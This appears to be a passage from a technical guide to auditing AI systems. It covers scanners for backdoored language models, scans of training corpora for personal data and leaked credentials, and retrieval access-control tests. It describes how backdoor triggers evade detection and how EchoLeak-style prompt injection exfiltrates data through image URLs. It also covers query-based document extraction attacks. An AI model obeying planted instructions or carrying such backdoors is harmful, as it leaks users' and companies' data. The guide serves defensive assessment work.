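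The test of the scanner covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of these, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, its actual false positive rate could still be about 21%.

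Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but this is less true of the fourth step, which has to measure a particular kind of change. For the six coding models, they used a program that finds security flaws in code, which an assessor who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to run.

The scanner missed five of the fixed-sentence models because the trigger didn't stand out among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it often works. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. An attacker could reduce this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

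BAIT, an earlier method, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models and 43% of the small Qwen models, while their scanner detected 83% and 67%. BAIT scored 1.00 on one round of tests in a US government research programme, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The poisoned open models that the report describes used random sentences as both triggers and outputs, which suits BAIT because it looks for a fixed output.

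Later tests of the new scanner were less favourable. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the published version on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, using a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor.

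### Trying a list of phrases

A cruder method adds thousands of words, one at a time, to ordinary prompts to see which change the answers. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on each model. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17. Three methods that gradually adjust a string to provoke the bad behaviour never recovered the trigger and found general jailbreaks instead.

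However, the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves. The experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but a real assessor first has to think of it.

A word that changes the answers isn't necessarily a planted trigger either. In one model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label. *CSO-LLM* (2026) ranked phrases by how strongly they pushed a sentiment model towards "positive". The real trigger came 1,892nd, because words such as "beautifully" do indicate positive sentiment. In the heat pump company's sorting model, "invoice" would probably push just as strongly towards "routine".

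### Localize-and-Detect: finding an affected task

Some poisoned models misbehave on one kind of task rather than in response to a trigger phrase. For example, a model might mention a certain company whenever somebody asks for a short poem. Sun and colleagues ran Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on 18 such models, and it flagged none.

One method compares the fine-tuned model with the original. It requires only a list of tasks that an attacker might have chosen and the ability to query both models and see the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. In the study that introduced the method, the list had 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each.

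In the first stage, the original model writes up to 64 tokens in answer to each prompt. Both models then read this same text, and at each position the software compares their predictions for the next token:

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give to each possible token, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 when the predictions are identical and about 0.69 when the models give probability to entirely different tokens. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.10. The software averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

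Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so the second stage compares the models' written answers. It collects 90 answers from each model for each of the three tasks, then searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original model's, ignoring words copied from the prompt. If one of these appears in at least 60% of the answers, the method reports the task as poisoned.

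The method reported the correct task for 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 61 of 108 poisoned versions of Qwen2.5 7B. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, and that model had learned to write "make sure" regularly in summaries. The 95% interval for the false positive rate is 0.6% to 17%.

About half the attacks were weak. Sun and colleagues call an attack successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of the answers, and the method found the right task for 45 of the 53 successful Llama attacks. But the method also uses 60% as its threshold, so its detections partly match the successful attacks by design. An attacker promoting a repair firm might be satisfied with 40% of the answers, which the method would usually miss.

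The method also missed two successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems, because the original model often wrote about birds too. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141 tasks, it classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. For 12 models whose training data covered 40 or 100 harmless tasks instead of 20, the method found at most two of the poisoned tasks. Keeping the top ten tasks instead of three raised this to eight but required generating more than three times as many answers.

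### An auditing agent with the data and both models

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has the customer's training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave all three to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent reads some of the training examples, and other copies of a model summarise the rest. It then questions both models and runs a set of 330 harmful requests, adding any trigger or code it suspects. It gives the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

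One attack fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, so a test in plain English would have missed the effect. The agent testing the model worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model could not interpret the question, but the fine-tuned model answered in cipher.

The researchers tested eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, all on OpenAI models, and audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of poisoned models that detected the attack:

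| What the agent could use | Detected with no false positives | Detected with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The 56.2% detection rate with all tools is less reliable than it looks because it depends on allowing one false alarm. The five harmless models were each audited 20 times, so a 1% false positive rate is one audit in 100. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm lowers the detection rate to 6.2%. The 45.3% in the row above is probably a better guide, though it also rests on only five harmless models.

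When given all the tools, the agent caught every attack at least once. It did worst on a model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model, because the numbers looked harmless. Some of its false alarms were reasonable. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though nobody had intended this.

The heat pump company could use the same approach on its sorting model, but it would have to replace the harmful requests with urgent tickets, because a test that uses requests about bombs would not detect a model that files gas leaks under "routine".

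### How little a clean result rules out

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model further, and others whose trigger is several strings spread over a conversation. A test that puts one phrase in front of one question won't set off either kind. Tests can also miss the behaviour a backdoor causes. For example, a scan for insecure code wouldn't detect a backdoor that makes a model disclose retrieved documents.

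Suppose that 2% of the models on a download site have a backdoor, that half of these backdoors are of a kind a scanner can detect, and that the scanner catches 88% of that half. It then misses 56% of all the backdoors. Even if the scanner has no false positives, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor only from 2% to about 1.1%. The assessor should therefore report which triggers and behaviours the test covered instead of calling the model clean.

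### Trying "blue folder" on the sorting model

The 38 "routine" labels on the heat pump company's 40 "blue folder" tickets can't show whether the model learned to rely on the phrase, but a test can. The assessor takes 200 urgent tickets that the model has never seen and adds a sentence to each. The company also retrains the model without the 40 tickets. In this invented result, the figures are the number of urgent tickets marked routine:

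| Added sentence | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| "I have the green folder here." | 8 | 8 |
| "I have the blue folder here." | 148 | 9 |

The green folder test shows that an extra sentence about stationery isn't enough to change the label. The retraining test shows that the effect came from the 40 tickets. The company should stop using the current model, wherever the tickets came from.

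The test can't show whether somebody planted the tickets, so the assessor still has to check where they came from. Without the data, the assessor would also have been unlikely to try "blue folder", because there are so many two-word phrases.

An assessor can also start from the model: if a scanner recovers a strange string from it, the assessor can search the training data for that string and read every example that contains it. If "blue folder" had changed nothing, the 40 tickets would be less worrying but could still be poisoned, because the trigger might need a second phrase. The assessor could check by adding the other wording that the 38 routine tickets share.

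## Finding personal data and credentials in corpora and training sets

Even an unpoisoned corpus can contain material that some of its readers shouldn't see. For example, a salary table that is appropriate in a corpus only the personnel department can search would be a leak if that corpus served the whole company. A scanner can't distinguish these cases from the text alone, so the assessor needs the map of data stores, which shows who receives answers from each one.

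| Kind of material | Example at the heat pump company | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | A customer's address in a repair ticket | That customer and the support staff |
| Credentials | A password that an installer pasted into a ticket | The installer |
| Trade secrets | The price the company pays for compressors | The purchasing department |
| Unlawful material | An image of child abuse in a web crawl | Nobody except the authorities |

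Text from a public website can be sensitive too. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) explain that EU data protection law covers personal data even if it is public, while California's law exempts much of what people have published about themselves. They also draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows as people in a given setting expect. An installer who posts a phone number on a forum expects other installers to call, but probably doesn't expect an assistant to give the number to customers.

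The NSA and its partner agencies recommend sorting data by sensitivity and generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. An answer based on a public manual and a confidential price list would then be confidential. OWASP's *Development-time threats* adds that retrieval corpora often hold company secrets and need the same security controls as training data.

For each item found, the inventory should record:

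- the kind of material and whom it concerns
- who may read it
- the source, file and version
- the number of copies
- whether somebody has confirmed it, and what the company did about it

The inventory should store a keyed hash of each password or address instead of the item itself, so that the inventory doesn't leak the data too. The assessor can use the hash to recognise the item again, and nobody can compute it without the secret key. An ordinary hash is too weak for a phone number, because a computer can quickly hash every possible number and look for the match.

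### Patterns, checksums and entropy

The scan starts with regular expressions, which describe the form of a string, such as characters followed by an @ sign and a domain. They are fast enough for any corpus but produce many false matches. For example, 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, looks like a Dallas phone number.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran an improved set of patterns over the Pile, an open training set of 383 billion tokens. They added rules to drop placeholders such as 123-456-7890, impossible area codes, and numbers that appear near words such as "ISBN". They then checked a sample of the hits by hand to estimate how many were real:

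| Type | Hits | Estimated true hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| The same, with the +1 country code | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

The researchers didn't measure how much personal data the patterns missed. Their phone patterns would find almost none of the heat pump company's French customers' numbers, so the company would have to write its own patterns.

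Some numbers contain a check digit, which lets software reject most false hits. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. For the short number 4267, the sum is 7 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 20, so it passes, while 4268 gives 21 and fails. One random number in ten passes, so if the ticket archive contains 5,000 order numbers as long as card numbers, about 500 of them will look valid.

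Many keys and passwords have no fixed form, so scanners also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and H is in bits per character. The string "aaaaaaaa" has an entropy of 0. In "password", the letter s appears twice and six other letters appear once each, so

H = (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75

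Eight different characters in random order have a Shannon entropy of 3 bits per character, only slightly more than "password". The string "abcdefgh" also scores 3, because the formula doesn't depend on order. Entropy works better on long keys, since 32 different characters score 5. But a hexadecimal key has only 16 possible characters and can't score above 4, so it needs a lower threshold.

Entropy checks also produce many false hits on web pages, which contain random-looking file names and encoded images. Pattern matching produces false hits too. In an example from *Argus* (2025), a pattern matches a web address with "readonly" as both user name and password, which a person can see probably isn't a secret. Argus uses a language model to assess each match along with other evidence, such as whether the string looks like a placeholder or has the right format for its type.

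### Names and context

A named-entity recogniser is a model trained to mark names of people, places and organisations in text. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, combines one with regular expressions. Presidio makes many mistakes. When Hong and colleagues used it on image captions, they had to discard names such as Peter Pan and George Washington, and it flagged random strings as identification numbers. Subramani and colleagues say tools like Presidio do slightly better than regular expressions but are too slow for a pretraining corpus.

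Neither method would recognise all sensitive information. Suppose a customer writes that the heating must be back on tonight because her husband is on oxygen at home. This is health data about an identifiable person, but the sentence contains no name, number or diagnosis. Trade secrets are hard to find for the same reason. The assessor can search for supplier names, project names and markings such as "internal", but somebody in the purchasing department has to explain which prices are secret.

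A language model can classify such passages if its prompt describes what the company considers sensitive. The model should run on the company's own systems, or under a contract that covers this use, because sending passwords to an outside provider may itself be a disclosure.

*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1-score of 0.985 for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. This score combines precision, the share of flagged candidates that are real secrets, with recall, the share of real secrets found. The test had 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 false ones, a much higher proportion of real secrets than in most corpora. If the model misclassifies 1.5% of each kind and only 100 of 10,000 candidates are real, it will flag about 98 real secrets and 149 false ones. All the candidates were selected with regular expressions, so the test can't show whether the model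 would find secrets that the patterns miss. An assessor should also test the model on some documents that no pattern flagged.

### What one scanner found and missed

Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, compiled a list of 194 credentials that one organisation's web applications were sending to visitors' browsers, then tested nine scanners on it. The recall and F1-score reported for the best scanner give these counts:

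| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Hits | 175 |
| True hits | 151 |
| False hits | 24 |
| Misses | 43 |

The scanner's precision was 86% (151 of 175 hits), so a reviewer reading its hits would find few false alarms. But it missed 43 of the 194 credentials, a false negative rate of 22%. The best scanner that only read files, without examining the running application, found 71. All nine scanners together found 167, and only a person had found the other 27.

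Some developers had encrypted their applications' settings but left the decryption key in the same file. The list included 37 of these encrypted blocks, and every scanner that only read files missed them. An assessor should therefore record encrypted or encoded content as unscanned, not as clean.

All the credentials came from one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft Azure, and Gorijala had developed one of the tested scanners, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The false negative rates may also be too low, because a language model and a human analyst compiled the list of credentials, and any that both missed aren't on it.

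The heat pump company can run a similar test by planting invented passwords, phone numbers and addresses in a copy of its corpus. The test items should include French and German formats, and numbers that customers have written with dots or split over two lines.

### Copies and reviewers

Software should group identical hits before anyone reviews them. An installer's password may appear in 40 tickets because every reply quotes the original email. The company only has to revoke the password once, but it has to remove it from all 40 tickets. A model trained on the tickets is also more likely to memorise the password because it is repeated.

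Human reviewers then decide which hits are real. This review can expose the data to more people, so Subramani and colleagues advise against outsourcing it. Reviewers often need only the surrounding text and a partly hidden value. They should start with credentials that may still work and with health data, then read a random sample of unflagged documents from each store.

### Images, metadata and old versions

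A scan of the extracted text can miss most of what a customer attaches to a ticket. For example, a photo of a leaking heat pump may also show an invoice, and the photo's metadata may contain the coordinates of the house. The assessor should run text recognition on images and scanned PDFs, open attachments and archives, and scan the metadata separately. Images should be checked even if the current parser ignores them, because a later version may read them.

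Hong and colleagues searched 12.8 million images and their captions for personal data. The detection tool Presidio flagged names in the text inside 3.3 million images and in 1.3 million captions, though many of these were false positives. About 102,000 images had a location field in their metadata. The researchers examined 5,000 of these fields and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had a person's full name in the metadata.

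Deleted sentences in a document's change history and hidden columns in a spreadsheet are also easy to overlook. Web datasets can keep old data too. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer worked, but the dataset still contained the captions.

Logs need their own scan because people paste things into a chat that they would not put in a document. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of sessions with a security agent, OpenAI project keys appeared in prompts from 112 usernames. The most common leak was a whole settings file, which users pasted so the agent could continue a failed task. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 138 public AI applications that logged credentials and 62 that logged medical data. It also found 357 different tokens in packaged copies of applications on Hugging Face, although the site scans for secrets.

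### Working credentials in Common Crawl

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, searched Common Crawl's December 2024 archive for credentials using Truffle Security's scanner, TruffleHog. The archive contains 2.67 billion pages in 400 terabytes of data. TruffleHog tried each suspected credential on the service it belonged to and reported only those that worked.

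It found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in 970. The page count is much higher because 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page. One key for a service that rates neighbourhoods appeared 57,029 times.

The title overstates what the search found. Leon didn't have DeepSeek's training data and relied on DeepSeek's use of Common Crawl. Developers usually filter such data heavily, so some of these pages probably never reached a model. The count also leaves out thousands of strings that looked like secrets but that the scanner couldn't confirm. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns more generally that security vendors' counts aren't a census, because they depend on what the scanner detects, how it handles duplicates and whether it checks that credentials work.

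Truffle Security later searched the November 2025 archive for one type of Google key (Leon, *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*). For years, Google had told developers they could safely put these keys in public web pages, where they identified a project for services such as Maps. But if somebody enabled Gemini for the same project, an existing key could also open files uploaded to Gemini. The search found 2,863 such keys, including some of Google's own.

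The second search covered only one kind of key, so its lower number doesn't mean that the web has become safer. It is more useful as a warning that scan results can become outdated, since ignoring these keys would have been correct in 2022. The inventory should therefore record what each key gives access to, and the company should check again whenever it enables a new service.

Google first told the researchers that this behaviour was intended. After they sent examples from Google's own websites, it reclassified the report as a bug and began blocking the exposed keys' access to Gemini. Google was still working on the underlying cause in February 2026.

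### Confirming a credential without misusing it

Trying a password is a way of using it, so an assessor needs permission first. If a credential turns up in the heat pump company's corpus, the safest procedure is:

1. Record the file, the type of credential and its first few characters. Don't email the full value to the support address, because the assistant indexes those emails.
2. Ask the owner to look up the credential in the service's administration page. This often shows whether it still works and when somebody last used it, so nobody has to log in with it.
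3. If that doesn't settle the question and the written authorisation covers a test, make one request that returns as little as possible. Log the time and stop there, even if the credential would open more.
4. Have the owner revoke the credential, issue a new one and check the access log for strangers. The owner should do this even if the test was inconclusive.

The third step can be very limited. According to Willison (2026), Truffle Security confirmed the 2,863 Google keys by requesting Gemini's list of available models. This kind of request shows that a key works without opening anyone's files, and Google had confirmed that it was within the scope of its vulnerability reporting programme.

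The heat pump company can't authorise tests on other people's accounts. If its crawler collects a key from a supplier's website, the assessor should report the key, without testing it, to the supplier or the service that issued it. For the 2025 search, Truffle Security decided that contacting about 12,000 website owners was impractical, so it contacted the services with the most affected users and helped them revoke or replace several thousand keys.

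The owner also has to replace the credential everywhere it is used. Gorijala found the same credentials in the live and test versions of several applications, so replacing them only in the live version could leave the test version open to anyone who had copied the old credentials.

### The audit of CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a public training set of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples. They combined text recognition, Presidio and keyword searches, then checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates.

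The search for CVs shows how much work the manual stage takes:

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Text matched words such as "résumé" or "cover letter", and the image still downloaded | 3,634 |
| A person judged it a legible CV or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake | 805 |
| At least three details matched a real person's online profile or a news report | 168 |

The sample was one thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 images suggest a total of about 168,000, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The researchers report the lower end. The real number is probably higher, since the keyword search missed some CVs and not everyone has a public profile. Some of the 168 images disclosed a disability, a criminal record or children's birth dates.

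CommonPool's developers tried to protect people by blurring faces. To test this, the researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the developers' detector had found none. A manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of these, which suggests that at least 100 million images in the full dataset have unblurred faces. Most of these faces are small and may be hard to recognise. The second detector also misses some faces, so the total could be higher.

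### What happened to LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of about 5 billion image links. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of these instances, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, which also gives the total. The researchers used hashes to identify known images and had checked only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

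LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024, it released a new version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations, The Decoder reports. Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already identified, so it can't show that no others remain. An assessor who comes across such an image should stop, make no copies, and have the company's lawyers contact the authorities.

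### Removal, masking and invented values

The company has to decide how to handle lawful but sensitive material. For example, a ticket might say that Claire Morel of 8 rue des Lilas in Annecy fixed a noisy heat pump by tightening a bracket. The repair advice is useful, but other customers shouldn't see her name or address.

| Method | Result | Cost in usefulness | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
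| Removal | The company deletes the ticket | The assistant loses the repair advice | Other copies may survive |
| Masking | "[NAME] of [ADDRESS] tightened a bracket" | Staff can't tell whether two tickets came from one customer | A name that the scanner missed stands out |
| Invented values | "Julie Petit of 3 rue Haute in Dijon tightened a bracket" | The assistant may repeat false details as facts | Other details may still identify her |

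The NSA and its partners call the third method "data masking". They recommend realistic values with the same distribution as the originals, so that a model can still learn from the data. This suits the fine-tuning set, because the small model can learn the format of addresses without anyone's real address. It is a poor choice for a retrieval corpus, because an employee who asks about Julie Petit could get a false address in Dijon and send an engineer there. Real names that the masking missed are also harder to spot among invented ones, so the result is harder both to check and to exploit.

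Masking every name in a ticket doesn't make it anonymous. If a masked ticket mentions a school in Annecy with three units of a certain model, the assessor can count how many customers fit that description. If 400 customers live or work in Annecy, nine of them have that model and only one of those is a school, the ticket still identifies the customer. Replacing "Annecy" with "eastern France" would help but make the ticket less useful for studying faults that occur in mountain winters. Partial masking has similar limits, since an area code or the end of an email address can reveal where somebody lives.

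Obscuring personal data sometimes makes a dataset only slightly less useful. CommonPool's developers found that models trained on blurred faces did about as well in their tests as models trained on the originals. But the blurred-face models could still predict race and gender better than chance. The developers also published the position of each detected face so that the download program could blur it, and anyone can use those positions to extract the faces.

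Replacing real credentials in program code with invented ones solves only part of the problem. A made-up key gives no access to anything, but Leon points out that it is indistinguishable from a real one during training, so a model may still learn to write keys directly into code. Replacing the key with code that reads it from a secure store would give the model a better example.

Cleaning a training set may also affect what a model memorises from the data that remains. Hong and colleagues cite research in which removing personal data led a model to memorise some of what was left, but Subramani and colleagues say that better filtering can also protect items the filter missed. The company therefore can't assume that removing 90% of the sensitive data will reduce leakage by 90%.

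## Testing whether a retrieval system discloses its documents

A retrieval system can disclose a document by giving a correct answer to the wrong person. Suppose a customer asks the heat pump company's assistant how much discount staff may offer, and the assistant gives the figure from the wiki. Nobody has attacked the system, but the customer now knows something the company meant to keep among its staff. The assessor therefore begins with access control, checking whether each user receives only what they may read.

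### A matrix of users and canary documents

The assessor works on a copy of the system, as in the tests with planted false documents, and adds one canary document to every area that has its own permissions. Each canary contains an invented fact with a unique code, such as a discount scheme called Heron-4417. The assessor then uses test accounts for each kind of user to ask about every canary.

Each cell in the invented results below shows the permission setting, then one word for whether the search returned the canary and one for whether the answer disclosed it.

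| User | Public manual | Customer A's ticket | Discount page | Compressor prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | Allowed: yes, yes | Allowed: yes, yes | Denied: yes, no | Denied: no, no |
| Customer B | Allowed: yes, yes | Denied: yes, yes | Denied: yes, no | Denied: no, no |
| Support employee | Allowed: yes, yes | Allowed: yes, yes | Allowed: yes, yes | Denied: no, no |
| Purchasing employee | Allowed: yes, yes | Denied: no, no | Allowed: yes, yes | Allowed: no, no |

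The search returned material the user was not permitted to see three times, but only one of these failures appeared in an answer. The other two still count as failures because the model received the discount page, even though it did not mention the scheme.

In the bottom row of the last column, the search didn't return the compressor prices to the purchasing employee, even though she is allowed to read them. Perhaps the indexing program skipped the file. The assessor therefore can't tell from the three denials above that cell whether the permissions work, and has to fix the canary and repeat the column's tests.

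Permission errors usually affect a whole folder or group, so testing one more boundary tells the assessor more than asking the same question fifty times. Some boundaries are easy to forget:

- An employee moves from purchasing to support and should lose access to the prices.
- A support employee asks a question, and a customer then asks the same one. If the system saves answers to save money, the customer may get the employee's answer.
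- The answer reveals nothing, but the list of sources under it includes a file called "Lyon depot closure".

### Filtering before or after the search

A permission filter can run before the search, so that the software compares the question only with passages the user may read. It can also run after the search, removing any forbidden passages from the ten closest matches in the whole corpus before the model sees them.

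Filtering after retrieval is easier to add to an existing system, but it can leave the user with nothing. If a customer is allowed to see one in ten of the relevant passages, and these are scattered randomly through the ranking, the top ten will contain none of them about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The assistant then says it has no information, even if the right manual was ranked eleventh. An empty result can also leak information. If the assistant finds nothing on "Lyon depot closure" but returns ten loosely related passages for an invented subject, the customer can guess that restricted documents on the closure exist. An assessor can test for this by comparing the responses to questions about canaries with the responses to questions about subjects absent from the corpus.

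Filtering beforehand avoids both problems, but it relies on permissions copied into the index with each passage, and these copies can be out of date. To measure the delay, the assessor removes a test account from a group and asks the same question from that account immediately, an hour later and after the next index update. Filtering beforehand can also make searches in some vector databases slower or less accurate.

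The safest arrangement is to filter documents before the search and then check the ten results against the permissions in the original file system. This adds ten lookups per question, and the assistant has to stop answering from those files when the file system is unavailable. Removing forbidden material from the finished answer is a poor substitute because the model has already used it.

### What Copilot kept after a deletion

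*ConfusedPilot* examines Microsoft 365 Copilot as a possible "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker is an employee who can store and share documents but can't otherwise tamper with the system. They found that a deleted document could still change Copilot's answers. They also describe how Copilot's caching during retrieval could leak secret data, and recommend better cache management and stricter access control.

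The experiments used one product in 2024, so they don't show that today's Copilot does the same. But any system that keeps copies for speed could have this fault, and testing for it takes little work. The assessor deletes a canary, asks about it at intervals, and records separately when it disappears from the search results and from the answers. If the code still appears in answers after the search has stopped returning it, the assistant is getting it from a cache, its memory or the conversation history.

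The assessor should check the retrieval log instead of relying on the sources the assistant lists. RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that text in a document could make Copilot answer without citing any source.

### EchoLeak

In EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), Copilot used only documents that the employee asking the question was allowed to read, so a permission matrix would have shown no failure. The risk came from putting a stranger's text and the company's documents together in the model's context.

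Aim Security discovered the flaw, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out its stages:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search returns the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts some of the internal material into a web address in its answer.
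4. The employee's program automatically contacts that address to load an image, which delivers the material to the outsider.

Reports call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click anything, though she does have to use Copilot. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting planted instructions, its filter for removing outside links, and its list of sites from which the program could load images.

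Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the two companies published the details on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

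Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another disclosure flaw in Copilot, from June 2026, after the repair. Its description is nearly identical to that of the earlier flaw, but the entry is too short to show whether the stages were the same.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A classifier that looks for planted instructions is probabilistic, while blocking the program from loading outside images is deterministic, because data can't leave through image requests even if the model obeys the attacker. The company says it designs its systems on the assumption that some planted instructions will get through.

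An assessor can test the two separately. To test the model, the assessor plants a harmless document that asks for a canary code to appear in an address on the assessor's own server, and counts how often the answer contains it. To test the outgoing route, the assessor skips the model, makes the chat window display a prepared answer with such an address, and checks whether the server receives a request. One request is enough to fail that part of the test. Microsoft lists other routes to try:

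- links that a user might click
- tools that can write somewhere public
- tools whose use an outsider can observe, so that each call or missing call gives away one bit

The server log matters more than the logs on the employee's computer. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, hidden text in an email could make the agent send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and company monitoring could have missed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* says OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and that the flaw was not evidence of a campaign against users.

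Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside emails apart from internal documents in the prompt, or out of it altogether. The heat pump company could do this for questions about its internal wiki, but not for a support assistant whose main job is to read customers' messages.

### Getting documents out by asking

A user with permission to ask questions may still collect far more than the company intended. The company might be willing to let customers read one installation manual at a time, but not to let a competitor copy all of them.

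In their survey of 72 sources, Bodea and colleagues separate deliberate manipulation from leakage that follows from how the system works. They criticise many papers for promising to prevent "leakage" without explaining which data would leak from where. A company reading such a claim should ask whether the defence protects the database, the passages the search returns, or what users type. The survey is weaker on the newest attacks because its final search was in July 2025 and it excluded preprints less than a year old.

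The simplest extraction attempt is a direct request, which Tran and colleagues describe as having two parts. The first is text on some subject, which determines the passages the search returns, and the second is an instruction for the model to repeat them. An attacker who knows nothing about the corpus can use random web text for the first part.

Repeated direct requests soon return the same passages. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this. A second language model writes questions that look normal, such as a patient's enquiry, but each contains an instruction to reveal the retrieved text. After every reply, the attack picks out keywords, estimates which subjects are common in the corpus, and chooses a next subject that differs from those already covered.

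The researchers tested this on medical conversations, company emails and invented financial records. They sent 250 queries per attack, and the search returned three passages each time. These are some results for the medical corpus with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023:

| Attack | Leaked chunks, with repeats | Different chunks |
|---|---|---|
| TGTB | 650 | 103 |
| GEA | 1,039 | 277 |
| Pirate, the best earlier attack | – | 445 |
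| ALDEN | – | 574 |

ALDEN obtained 29% more different chunks than Pirate. Only about a quarter of the chunks in GEA's total were new, so a count that includes repeats can be very misleading. GEA's total is also higher than 750, the most passages that 250 searches could return at three each, so it must include text that the model repeated within an answer, or pieces smaller than a passage.

None of these numbers is a share of the corpus. If 574 chunks were 574 whole pages, they would be 11% of the heat pump company's 5,000-page wiki but 0.06% of its 900,000 tickets. An assessor can estimate the share by adding a different canary code to each of 200 randomly chosen wiki pages in the copy. If 250 questions extract 30 of the codes, the attack recovered about 15% of the wiki, with a 95% interval of 11% to 21%. The report should give this figure with the number of questions and the number of passages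 per question. Lyu and colleagues found that returning more passages increased the leakage.

An attacker can also leave out the instruction and ask only ordinary questions. If the assistant quotes at length, forty questions, each about a different fault code, could extract most of a repair manual. A filter that looks for suspicious wording won't detect this, so the company should also log how many different documents each account has received. A customer with a broken heat pump usually asks about one model, while someone copying the corpus has to keep moving to new subjects.

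### Ten turns instead of one

Most extraction tests start a new session for each question, but people use assistants in conversations. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) ran 200 ten-turn conversations under each of several conditions. They counted email addresses and phone numbers that three older open models had memorised in training. The retrieval corpus, taken from Wikipedia, contained none of them.

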